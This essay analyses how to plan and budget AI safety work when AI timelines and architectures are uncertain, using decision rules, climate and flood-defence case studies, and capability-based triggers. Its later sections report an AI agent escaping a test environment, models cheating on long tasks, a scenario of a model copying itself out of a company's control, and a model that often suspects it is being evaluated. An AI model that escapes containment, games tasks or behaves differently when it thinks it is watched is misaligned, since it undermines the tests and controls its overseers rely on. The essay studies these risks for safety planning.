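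A transfer fraction well above zero seems reasonable for interpretability, though nobody can yet put a number on it. The benefit itself is also uncertain. Barez and colleagues say the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested, and they want funders to compare the likely safety gain with other uses of the money before investing heavily.

**Theory.** The case for theoretical work is that it might outlast any design. According to a grant summary in Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, superintelligent systems were unlikely to use the architectures of the day, which might be a reason to build up long-term research capabilities. Researchers introduced the transformer the following year. Someone who had spent 2016 on tools for one particular kind of language network would have had to redo much of that work. But even theory that doesn't depend on a particular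 architecture has no value if its assumptions fit no system that anyone builds.

### Near dates or later ones

The factor of two in the budget model represents a long-running dispute about which AGI arrival dates to prepare for. One side wants to concentrate on the possibility that AGI arrives soon, because there would be little time left to prepare and later researchers could not help. The other side wants to prepare for later dates, because more time allows larger projects.

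*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) argues mostly for leaving specific research until later. The details of distant risks are hard to foresee, so specific research done decades early may address the wrong problem or duplicate what better tools will later make easy. Ord thought it could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same work done later. Recruiting people, improving organisations and working out which problems matter could have ten times the value if done early, because the benefits build up. Research that has to proceed in stages, each depending on the last, is an exception to the case for waiting, since extra people at the end cannot make up for a late start.

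That advice relied on surveys in which experts gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. Growth has time to produce results if human-level AI is 25 to 35 years away, but mostly doesn't if it is five years away.

Cotton-Barratt answered that an early arrival deserves more attention than its probability suggests. The value of a little extra work on early AI, relative to later AI, is roughly

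(*p*ₛ / *p*ₗ) × (*n*ₛ / *n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ / *r*ₛ),

where *s* means soon and *l* means later. The probabilities are *p*, the relevance of today's work is *n*, and *r* is all the work that people will do on the problem before they need the answer. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates, whose medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so extra work on early AI was about three times as valuable, although early AI seemed less than a quarter as likely.

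In a second model, work done now attracts more work later, so past work on each problem keeps growing exponentially. The ratio then becomes 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which favours later AI by about half. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models. If "soon" meant continuation and "later" meant replacement, these estimates would change the factor of two in the budget model to between 3 and 15, and continuation would get between 56% and 87% of the money.

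Those figures deserve little trust. In the first model, the ratio is about 0.12 with everyone's lowest estimates and about 150 with everyone's highest. "Soon" also meant within 20 years of 2015, and more than half of that time has passed. The reason for the weighting still holds, though, because work on a problem is worth more when less total work will be done on it.

Two authors writing for Forethought accept that early scenarios are neglected but add that the amount of good at stake may depend on when AI research is fully automated. They guess that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future would be 30–50% more valuable with full automation by 2035 than by 2027, partly because a rushed transition makes extreme concentrations of power more likely. Someone deciding which of the two scenarios to work on should then pick 2027 only if they can reduce the risk of takeover by at least 30–50%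 more in that scenario. The authors admit that they could have ranked the two dates the other way if they had made the estimates on a different day, so the percentages are not much use to a planner.

Their distinction between people and money is much more useful. Experienced researchers and policymakers can start today, so their work probably does most good if AGI comes soon. Large funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well by the end of 2027, because building new organisations and training specialists takes time, so their money probably does more if AGI comes around 2035.

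*Broad Timelines* (Ord 2026) gives a median date of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% interval of three to a hundred years away. Ord thinks governments should hedge more against an early arrival, but that people already working on AI safety may be betting on one rather than just hedging. On Ord's figures, a project that takes five years to produce results has about a one-in-five chance of coming too late. This lowers its expected value by only about 20%, so it is still the better choice if it would do several times as much good as a quick project when finished in time.

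This is a strong objection to the blanket advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. But it doesn't apply to measures that must be ready at the start, such as a way to contain a dangerous model. Sarma and colleagues warn that many useful preparations may not be ready in time if the shortest credible timelines are right.

It would also be a mistake to treat replacement as the same thing as a late date. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted *a* years has a probability of

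*t* / (*a* + *t*)

of ending within the next *t* years. With transformers about nine years old, this gives a 25% chance of an equally important new paradigm within three years. The rule ignores everything known about AI except one date, so the figure is very rough, but the point affects the budget. If there is a 25% chance that a successor arrives too soon for later money to help, spending now becomes more useful in the replacement world, and that world's share rises from 54% to 59%.

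### Plans that cover several scenarios at once

A plan for one world often depends on a chain of assumptions. If a plan needs eight things to be true and each has an independent 90% chance, it has a 43% chance of working. Three independent plans that each have a 50% chance would give an 88% chance that at least one works. In practice, dividing the money makes each plan weaker, and plans can share a hidden assumption. For example, chain-of-thought monitoring and a test that relies on reading the model's reasoning would both fail if the reasoning became unreadable, so funding both gives less protection than funding two independent plans.

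A safety budget can cover both short and long timelines in the same way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that developers need an "anytime" approach, meaning safety measures they could put in place if AGI came soon. A planner can keep such measures ready and also fund research that needs a decade.

Individuals do not need to divide their time this way. In the 2026 interview, Ord recommends that governments and the safety community make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible arrival date, while each person specialises. An engineer who can improve this year's monitoring should do that, and a civil servant who could be running a ministry in ten years should not resign just because AI might arrive first. This works only if somebody tracks what everyone else is funding, because hundreds of people can each make a sensible choice and all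 neglect the same possible world.

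## Which decision rule to use when the probabilities are disputed

Splitting a budget in proportion to the probability of each world works only if the people who control the money roughly agree on the probabilities. When they don't, they can use a rule that needs no probabilities, such as choosing the plan with the smallest worst-case loss or the smallest worst-case regret. Both rules are flawed enough that neither should settle a decision alone. It is usually more useful to work out how likely each world would have to be for the choice to change.

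### Three plans and three rules

Suppose a government must choose among three plans. Plan A discounts the risk and makes no preparations for AGI. Plan B prepares in stages, starting with measures that are cheap or have a long lead time. Plan C prepares fully straight away. The table uses invented numbers to show the total loss under each plan, counting both the harm from AI and the cost of preparing.

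| Plan | Continuation world | Replacement world | Lasting-plateau world |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: discount the risk | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| B: staged preparation | 60 | 15 | 10 |
| C: full preparation | 40 | 30 | 30 |

Plan C does worse than B in the replacement world because much of what it buys fits only current architectures.

The break-even rule for single measures comes from minimising expected loss, which is the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. An adviser who is nearly certain of a lasting plateau might give the three worlds probabilities of 2%, 8% and 90%. Plan A's expected loss is then

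0.02 × 100 + 0.08 × 40 + 0.90 × 0 = 5.2.

| Probabilities of continuation, replacement and plateau | A | B | C | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 8%, 90% | 5.2 | 11.4 | 30.2 | A |
| 5%, 25%, 70% | 15 | 13.75 | 30.5 | B |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 68 | 41 | 36 | C |

Three advisers with these beliefs would recommend three different plans, even though they accept the same losses and follow the same rule.

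A government that wants to avoid the argument over probabilities could choose the plan with the smallest worst loss. That is Plan C, whose worst loss is 40, compared with 100 and 60 for the other plans. The government would pick C even if continuation had one chance in a million. Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe this as a central objection to the rule, which depends only on the worst state of the world, however bad that state is. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and the economy, calls the resulting decisions "often too conservative".

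The rule can also lead to reckless choices. If there is a fourth world in which AI causes a disaster that no plan can do much about, with a loss of 499 under Plan A and 500 under B and C, the rule picks A. Compared with B, A's loss is 1 lower in the fourth world but 40 higher in the continuation world. Puppe and Schlag show that if every outcome in some world is worse than every outcome in the others, a planner can ignore that world without violating the standard axioms behind the rule.

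Regret deals with this problem better. A plan's regret is its loss minus the loss of the best available plan in the same world. In the continuation world, the best plan is C, with a loss of 40, so Plan B's regret there is 60 − 40 = 20.

| Plan | Continuation | Replacement | Lasting plateau | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 25 | 0 | 60 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 0 | 15 | 30 | 30 |

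Minimising the largest regret picks Plan B. The hopeless world would not change this, because no plan's regret there is more than 1.

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) reports that Britain's National Grid uses the regret rule every year to decide which reinforcements to the electricity network to start. Anderson and Zachary also tested the rule on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, where costs ranged from 0 to 1. The regret rule led to an average cost of 0.329, compared with 0.343 for minimising the worst cost. A planner who knew the scenarios were equally likely and minimised expected cost would have averaged 0.325, only slightly less than the regret rule in this simple setting.

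The economist Charles Manski defends the regret rule as a way to act without first deciding which theory is true. His *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) criticises the habit of accepting one hypothesis and rejecting its rivals when the evidence fits several. Medical researchers, for example, usually keep the old treatment unless a test favours the new one strongly enough. They commonly allow a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better, but a 10–20% chance of missing one that is better, and nothing in the theory of testing justifies those figures. A government that assumed a ceiling on AI until somebody disproved it would make the same mistake.

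### How an option nobody chooses can change the decision

Suppose someone proposes Plan D, a full halt to AI development, with losses of 0, 60 and 90. It prevents all the harm in the continuation world but gives up a great deal in the other two.

| Plan | Continuation | Replacement | Lasting plateau | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 25 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 60 | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| C | 40 | 15 | 30 | 40 |
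| D | 0 | 45 | 90 | 90 |

The rule switches from B to C, although it does not pick D. The smallest achievable loss in the continuation world has dropped from 40 to 0, which adds 40 to the regret of every plan except D in that world. B's largest regret rises from 20 to 60. C's rises only from 30 to 40, because its largest regret used to be in the plateau world.

Critics consider this irrational. Nothing about B or C has changed, so a government that preferred B should not switch to C because of a plan it does not intend to adopt. The rule violates a principle that decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Minimizing expected loss never violates it. The adviser who gave continuation a 60% chance would also change plans when D appears, but would switch to D itself, whose expected loss is 30 compared with 36 for C.

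The flaw also makes the rule easy to manipulate. Suppose an official who wants Plan A adds a Plan E to the original three. Plan E cancels all safety work and puts the money into AI products, with a loss of 100 in both the continuation and replacement worlds and a gain of 60 in a lasting plateau. The largest regrets are then 60 for A, 70 for B, 90 for C and 85 for E, so the rule picks A. Anderson and Zachary prove that adding an option in this way can make the rule pick any option that is strictly the best in at least one scenario. Each of the original plans is best in one world, so an official could get any of them adopted.

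They also show that any reasonably well-behaved rule based on regrets that does satisfy the principle is the same as minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. Planners who want to use regret without any probabilities therefore have to accept this kind of inconsistency.

The rule can also lead to different decisions depending on whether a planner considers projects together or separately. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, a project costs 3 in the first scenario if it goes ahead and 4 in the second if it does not, and there are no other costs. Considered alone, the project should go ahead, because the largest regret is then 3 rather than 4. But with two identical projects, the largest regret is 8 for doing neither, 4 for doing one and 6 for doing both, so only one should go ahead. Two departments that each applied the rule to their own project would carry out both.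 Doing one can be a sensible hedge, but an organisation that uses the rule has to apply it to the whole budget at once.

Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that, under minimax regret, adding an option that isn't chosen can change the choice among the others. Manski replies in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) that the rule does not choose a dominated option, meaning one that another option beats in every world. The better option also has less regret in every world. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) treats the changes Chernoff objected to as evidence that the decision maker perceives ambiguity, rather than as mistakes.

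Defenders also replace the principle with a weaker one, under which an option that is not strictly the best in any world cannot change the choice among the others. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) includes this weaker principle among its axioms for a version of the rule. A badly designed halt with losses of 45, 60 and 90 would have no effect, because some other plan does better in each world. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this protects the rule from the decoy effect, in which a seller adds an obviously inferior product to make another one look attractive.

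This defence is reasonable but incomplete. Plan D changes the choice because it shows that the government could avoid the loss in the continuation world entirely, which is relevant to anyone who cares about missed opportunities. But if other countries would ignore a halt, D would not reduce the loss to 0 and should not be in the table. A government that uses the regret rule should therefore check the feasibility of the options it rejects as carefully as that of the option it chooses.

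### Which probabilities would change the choice

With or without D added to the original three plans, B has the lowest expected loss whenever continuation is less than about 43% likely and a lasting plateau is less than about 71% likely. The 30%, 50% and 20% used earlier to divide a budget among the three worlds are well within these limits. So two advisers who put the chance of continuation at 10% and 40% can both support B, as long as each puts the chance of a lasting plateau below about 71%.

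Some people's estimates fall outside the range. Ken Archer, who gives AGI a probability of zero, should choose A, and someone who shares Dario Amodei's short timelines should probably choose C or D. When D is available, C has the lowest expected loss only for some estimates that put continuation between 43% and 60%, and people who think continuation is more likely than that should choose D. The regret rule therefore picks C, a plan that few people with definite beliefs would want. Anderson and Zachary give an example in which the rule picks an option that no set of probabilities could justify.

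This approach requires much less agreement from a divided panel than a shared forecast would, but the panel must still agree on the losses, which may be harder. If staged preparation lost 80 in the continuation world instead of 60, C would become the better choice at a continuation probability of 27–33%, depending on how the remaining probability was divided between the other worlds.

### Robust Decision Making

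A table with three plans and three worlds is easy to check by hand. Robust Decision Making (RDM), which researchers at RAND developed, uses computer models to make a similar comparison across thousands of possible futures.

RDM grew out of an argument at RAND about models of combat. In April 1982, a British task force set off on a voyage of about two months to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina. Sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers refused, saying that their models were for insight, not prediction, and the sceptics asked how useful insight from an unreliable model could be. RDM rests on the idea that such a model can still be useful if it helps people decide which ships to send. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as making better decisions rather than better predictions.

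The steps are as follows, with an invented example from AI safety:

1. List the goals, the options and the uncertain facts, and build a model that calculates how each option turns out once the facts are fixed. For a monitoring programme, the uncertain facts might include when a new architecture arrives and whether it reasons in readable text.
2. Run every option through the model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of those facts.
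3. Search the results for a short description of the futures in which an option fails. Suppose the programme fails in 200 of 1,000 futures. A new architecture arrives within five years and reasons without text in 180 futures, and the programme fails in 150 of these. The description then covers 75% of the failures, and 83% of the futures it picks out are failures.
4. Repair the option, perhaps by adding a monitor that reads the network's internal activity, and test it again.
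5. Compare the trade-offs that remain, such as lower risk against higher cost, and let the people responsible choose.

Analysts usually go through these steps more than once. They use probabilities near the end, if at all, to ask how likely the conditions for failure would have to be for another option to be better. That question is narrower and more useful than asking when AGI will arrive.

RDM is a search for robust options, which do acceptably well in many futures even if they are best in none. One method is to count the futures in which each option's regret stays below a limit. With a limit of 20, Plan B passes in all three worlds. After Plan D is added, B still passes in two worlds and every other plan in only one, so B remains the preferred plan rather than C. But the choice of limit matters, and a government that refused to accept any loss above 40 would choose C.

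### The Colorado River study

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States, and the states that share it may have promised one another more water than it can provide. In 2010 seven states and the federal Bureau of Reclamation began a study of how to manage the river until 2060. The Bureau brought in RAND to help. According to *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022), the Bureau began exploring methods for deep uncertainty through this study.

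The analysts took river flows from historical records, evidence from before people kept records, and climate projections. They combined these with six scenarios for demand and two for how the reservoirs would operate, which gave 23,508 futures. A computer model then simulated the river and its 12 reservoirs month by month in each future. One of the main goals was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet.

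Existing management missed the goals in many futures. A search for a common cause found that the states along the lower river were in danger when the long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and there was also an eight-year drought with an average below 13 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) The historical record already included conditions like these, so nobody could dismiss them as an artefact of climate models.

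The analysts then tested four packages of measures, including desalination, wastewater reuse and farm conservation. In the model, each measure began only when reservoir levels or recent flows fell below a set threshold. In futures with declining supply, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5–7.5 billion a year. A package that put more weight on the environment protected the lake less well but cost about $5 billion.

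Researchers who extended the study measured regret as the extra water needed to keep Lake Mead at 1,000 feet. Regret was high for keeping the existing policy in dry futures and for building everything in wet ones. Plans that adjusted to conditions did better overall but still led to too little building in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. If a severe decline in supply was about 30% likely, probably none of the packages would be enough, and the states would need to consider bigger changes such as water markets.

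The states went ahead with some measures that looked worthwhile in most futures, but they have not solved the harder problem of sharing shortages. In 2026 the conservation group Western Resource Advocates reported that the states had been deadlocked for two years. A draft federal plan warned that in very dry futures "even large and unprecedented reductions may not be enough to stabilize storage".

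The method can't fairly be blamed for the drought or the deadlock, and nobody knows how the states would have managed the river without it. The study found the weakness that now matters most. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, hopes that such methods can repair broken conversations between experts, officials and the public. The Colorado case suggests they can help people agree on cheap measures, but it gives much less reason to expect agreement on who should bear the expensive ones.

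### Info-gap analysis

Info-gap analysis, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from one best estimate and asks how wrong it can be before a plan fails to meet a stated requirement. Suppose the best estimate is 5%, 25% and 70% for continuation, replacement and plateau, and the government will accept an expected loss of up to 25. The most damaging error would be to have put probability on the plateau that belongs to continuation. If *h* is the size of that error, Plan B's expected loss is

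13.75 + 50*h*,

which reaches 25 when *h* is 22.5 percentage points. Plan A can tolerate an error of only 10 points, and Plan C fails even if the estimate is right. So B is the most robust. But if the government will accept a loss of 35, C tolerates an error of 45 points and B only 42.5, so C comes out ahead.

This is useful when people trust their starting estimate but worry about its accuracy. It suits the dispute over AI architectures less well, because the experts disagree about the starting estimate itself. RDM doesn't need one, and it can show that a plan fails under conditions far from anyone's best guess.

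### Proposals to use these methods for AI

No published study appears to have applied every step of RDM to real AI safety options. Mengesha (2026) makes the most developed proposal in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, arguing that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what companies and governments would do together if prevention failed. In one scenario, a model copies itself out of a company's control but cannot improve itself, so no one is sure how dangerous it is.

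Mengesha wants a public authority to keep a registry of such scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans saying what they would do in each scenario, what would trigger that response and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between plans, and companies might have to post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. This helps when probabilities are disputed, because two organisations can compare their plans for an event without agreeing on how likely it is. But Mengesha recognises that companies have good reason to file vague plans that keep their options open. The proposal also covers only part of RDM, since nobody has run a model to find out which plans would fail.

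Writers on AI safety forums have suggested going further and simulating laboratories, governments and users as separate agents that react to one another. So far they have mostly outlined what such a model would contain.

Some existing models cover parts of this process. Charles Jones's model of spending on extinction risk, with its 10 million random draws, comes close to the second step, and his condition for when the best budget is zero resembles the third. But Jones varied only the size of one budget and did not compare different kinds of safety work. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) simulates an AI system and an organisation that decides how much authority to give it. The paper's preferred policy reduces the AI's authority when the quality of the AI's evidence deteriorates and restores it when the evidence improves. The policy relies on probabilities that it updates as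 evidence comes in, so it does not help people who cannot agree on probabilities to start from.

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) may be a better template, because experts on climate policy also disagree about which model is right. It builds 100 model structures from the published literature, derives candidate policies from them, and ranks the policies by their largest regret. It averages over uncertain numbers within each structure but doesn't assign probabilities to the structures themselves. An AI version could likewise use ordinary forecasts for quantities such as computing costs, and treat the continuation and replacement worlds as rival models.

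The main obstacle is that nobody has a model of AI safety as good as the Bureau of Reclamation's model of the river. Engineers know roughly how much water a desalination plant will add, but the effect of safety research on risk is a guess. Running a model thousands of times does not correct an assumption that is wrong in every run. For now, a simulation could probably help a laboratory find assumptions that its plans share, such as that an AI's reasoning will be readable, but its estimates of how much harm each plan would prevent would be very unreliable.

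### Choosing scenarios brings probabilities back in

Even with a good model, someone has to choose which scenarios to include. Anderson and Zachary argue that rules based on the worst cost or largest regret often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. If a planner sets *n* quantities, such as programme budgets, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the answer under fairly general conditions. For example, a laboratory setting two budgets could study 1,000 scenarios, but at most three would determine the result.

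Suppose the planner adds to the original three-plan example a world in which AI abilities jump suddenly, with losses of 300, 200 and 100 for Plans A, B and C. The regret rule's choice changes from B to C, however unlikely the jump is. Leaving that world out treats its probability as zero, while including it gives it as much influence as any other world. The planner therefore still has to judge whether the jump is plausible enough to include in the table, even without stating a probability.

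RDM is less sensitive to any one scenario, but if analysts count the futures in which a plan succeeds, the total still depends on how many futures of each kind they generated. A plan that works only in the continuation world will look much better if 600 of 1,000 futures are continuation worlds than if 100 are. Careful analysts therefore use the futures to describe when a plan fails, and do not report the share of successes as if it were a probability.

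Anderson and Zachary suggest a compromise in which planners agree on a few core scenarios, attach more extreme versions to each, and state only that an extreme version is less likely than its core. This requires some judgement about probabilities but no precise numbers. For the sudden jump, planners can also return to expected loss and calculate how likely the jump must be to change their choice. With starting probabilities of 5%, 25% and 70% for the three original worlds, C becomes better than B only if the jump has more than about a 14% chance.

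## How to set triggers that leave time to act

Staged preparation works well when experts dispute the probabilities, but it needs a rule for when each stage begins. Safety measures take time to work, so they have to start well before AI reaches the dangerous level. At the current pace, a measure that takes a year should start when AI has about a seventh of the ability that would make it dangerous. AI has probably already passed that point for some dangers, but the available measurements are too poor to confirm it.

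### London's flood defences

In an adaptive policy pathway, planners decide in advance which observations will trigger each measure in a sequence. A standard example is the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London, has protected the city from high tides since 1982. The sea is rising, and nobody knows exactly when the Barrier will no longer be enough.

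Without trying to guess the date, the agency repairs and raises the existing river walls, which is useful however fast the sea rises. It keeps riverside land free for larger defences, so that building them will take less time. It also tracks ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls and how often the Barrier closes. A 2023 revision set 2040 as the deadline for choosing an upgrade or replacement and 2070 for having it in operation, a lead time of thirty years. If the sea rises 5 mm a year, it will rise 15 cm in that time, so the agency has to decide while the sea is at least 15 cm below the level the present Barrier can handle.

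An AI laboratory could plan in the same way by improving its security now, writing and rehearsing a procedure for containing a dangerous model, and deciding which test result would trigger it. But the sea rises by roughly the same amount each year, while AI ability multiplies on one widely used measure.

### The trigger formula

Suppose ability is now *A* and doubles every *d* months. After *L* months it will be *A* × 2^(*L*/*d*). A measure that takes *L* months is ready in time only if this is no more than the dangerous level *H*, so the latest point at which to start is

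*A* = *H* × 2^(−*L*/*d*).

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures a model's ability by the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The table uses *H* = 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, and gives the trigger in hours.

| Lead time | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 124 | 99 | 59 |
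| 6 months | 92 | 59 | 21 |
| 12 months | 51 | 21 | 2.6 |
| 24 months | 16 | 2.6 | 0.04 |

The last entry is under three minutes, which in practice means that the measure should have started years ago.

Even a large disagreement about the dangerous level changes the starting date fairly little. If one expert puts the level at 167 hours and another at 668, their estimates are two doublings apart, so with a doubling time of four months, their starting dates differ by only eight months. But an error of one year in the lead time moves the starting date by a full year.

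Planners can also change the lead time most easily. If the doubling time is four months, cutting the lead time from twelve months to three raises the trigger from 21 hours to 99. The laboratory then has nine more months to find out whether it needs the measure.

### What METR's figures imply

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the most recent figures, based on METR's data as of October 2026. Task length has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a task length of about 12 hours.

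If a laboratory regards month-long tasks (167 hours) as dangerous and needs one year to prepare for them, its trigger should be about 24 hours, or anywhere from 15 to 34 hours across the confidence interval. If the trend has continued from Opus 4.6, leading models passed 24 hours in about June 2026 and will reach 167 hours in about June 2027, so the laboratory should have started preparing last summer.

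It would be hard to tell when models had reached a 24-hour trigger, because the tasks behind METR's original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) noted in a February progress report. Cheating is also a problem on longer tasks. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours to be illegitimate. Counting these makes models look more capable than they are, so it would set off the trigger too early, which is usually less harmful than setting it off too late.

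Delays in measurement call for a lower trigger. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements may appear some time after a model's release, or not at all. A planner should add the expected delay to the lead time. A two-month delay lowers the trigger from 24 hours to 17. If the laboratory has already been using the model internally for months, the trigger should be lower still.

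The planner also has to choose how reliable a model must be before it counts as dangerous. Metavert's figures show some models completing tasks of 16 hours or more at a 50% success rate, but only three to four hours at 80%. The two trends run roughly parallel, so choosing 80% delays the trigger by about eight to ten months. That delay might be reasonable for a danger that depends on AI working alone for weeks, but it would be a mistake for computer break-ins, since an attacker can try repeatedly.

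### When the architecture changes

The formula works only if growth is smooth. With a doubling time of four months, if a new architecture also multiplied ability by eight during the year of preparation, the trigger would have to be 2.6 hours instead of 21. Nobody knows the size of such a jump in advance, and if it is large enough, no trigger based on today's models gives a year's warning.

A successor that starts out worse than LLMs is easier to plan for if someone is measuring it. Suppose LLMs level off at 40 hours, while a new design starts at one hour but doubles every two months. The best available score stays flat for over ten months, until the new design overtakes LLMs. About four months later, it reaches the danger level of 167 hours. Someone who watched only the leading model would have those four months to act, while someone who tested the new design separately would see it pass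 2.6 hours a year before it reached that level.

Each promising architecture needs its own measurements and trigger. Safeguards that must work on the first day, such as containment, should be ready before any trigger goes off.

### Observations that would tell the worlds apart

Sarma and colleagues list five things to track: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, the share of AI research that AI does, economic value, returns to investment in computing power, and abilities that matter for national security. They link each to a question that divides forecasters. Three of the five also help distinguish the continuation, replacement and lasting-plateau worlds.

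| Indicator | Continuation | Replacement | Lasting plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | LLMs keep passing new tests | LLMs stall on tests that another design passes | Every design stalls |
| AI's share of AI research | Rises and comes to include new research directions | Rises for routine work, until people or LLMs find a better design | Levels off |
| Gains from larger training runs | Continue well beyond $1 billion per run | Shrink for LLMs but not for a rival | Shrink for every design |

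Economic value is a poor guide because companies may be slow to adopt a very capable system. Security-related abilities don't help distinguish between the worlds either, but they should determine when security measures start in every world.

Replacement and a lasting plateau look the same until a rival design does well, so the most informative experiments are small ones that compare designs at equal computing power. Suppose such an experiment finds that a rival language model makes 20% more prediction error than a transformer, but that its error falls faster as computing power grows, with an exponent of 0.07 instead of 0.05. The rival will catch up when both have 1.2^(1/0.02), or about 9,000, times as much computing power as in the experiment. If the power used for leading models grows fivefold a year, that takes a little under six years. A planner who ran this comparison would get years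 of warning while the rival was still worse than the transformer.

A single indicator can be misleading. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' prediction errors after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took these as confirmation that pretraining still brings gains. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the error barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Someone tracking only that error in late 2025 could have concluded that the models had reached a ceiling. Yet they had improved greatly through reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards good answers, and from GPT-5.3 onwards the prediction error also began to fall quickly. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the error curve is partly a measurement artefact,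 and OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on a small amount of data.

Sarma and colleagues also suggest observations that should make planners reconsider any assumption of long timelines, including AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. These are sensible reasons to revise a forecast, but they come late as triggers. On METR's trend, models will reach two weeks of work, or 80 hours, in about January 2027 and 167 hours less than five months later. Yearly reviews would also be too slow, since task length grows about sevenfold in a year.

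### Automatic triggers or judgement

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated tests that researchers expected to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically afterwards. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, experts argue about what crossing them means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. On this view, indicators are useful for organising regular assessments and giving people a shared vocabulary.

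The Thames Barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, mostly because heavy rain had swollen the river. Its managers think it can safely close only about 50 times a year. A rule that required a new barrier after 50 closures would have committed billions of pounds because of one wet winter.

Several AI laboratories have nevertheless made if-then commitments. A company names a capability threshold, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and promises that if a model reaches it, certain protections will be in place before work goes further. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model was over the threshold for such weapons, though it had not established that it was. It is good for a trigger to apply in cases of doubt, because proof tends to come late.

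The trigger formula provides the best argument for binding commitments, because a trigger that leaves enough time to act has to go off while AI is still far from dangerous. At 24 hours, nothing alarming has happened, the model is probably selling well, and delay seems harmless. People who are free to decide then will usually wait. The record that Sarma and colleagues cite can support this argument as easily as theirs, since no government had committed to doing anything when AI passed those examinations.

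A policy can address both arguments by making the less disruptive steps automatic and leaving the more disruptive ones to judgement. When a model passes the trigger, the laboratory would have to tell the regulator, begin an independent assessment within a month and start preparing the measure. The laboratory would still decide whether to halt training or delay a release, but inaction should not be the default. The measure could go ahead on a fixed date unless a named executive published reasons for stopping it. A false alarm would then lead only to an assessment and some preparation.

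OpenAI is now asking for something more binding. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal lacks most of the parts that a trigger needs. As Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, it does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

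Altman and Brockman have a good reason to want shared rules. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A laboratory that expects its rivals to keep going if it pauses has a strong incentive to interpret its own thresholds leniently.

### Models that suspect a test

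An if-then commitment depends on tests to establish whether a model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough to continue. Both kinds of test become less reliable if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats this as part of a wider trend in which several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

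The 96% figure makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and the commitment to show adequate safeguards relies on that evidence. The figure doesn't show that the model behaved well only because it suspected a test. A model that had the same suspicion in 96% of its real work couldn't use it to tell the two settings apart, and might behave the same way in both.

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. AISI has built a tool that imitates the conditions in which people use coding agents. When AISI asked four models from 2025 to tell the resulting transcripts from records of real use, they did little better than chance. The 96% figure for a later model suggests that testers will have to keep improving their imitations, though the two results come from different kinds of test.

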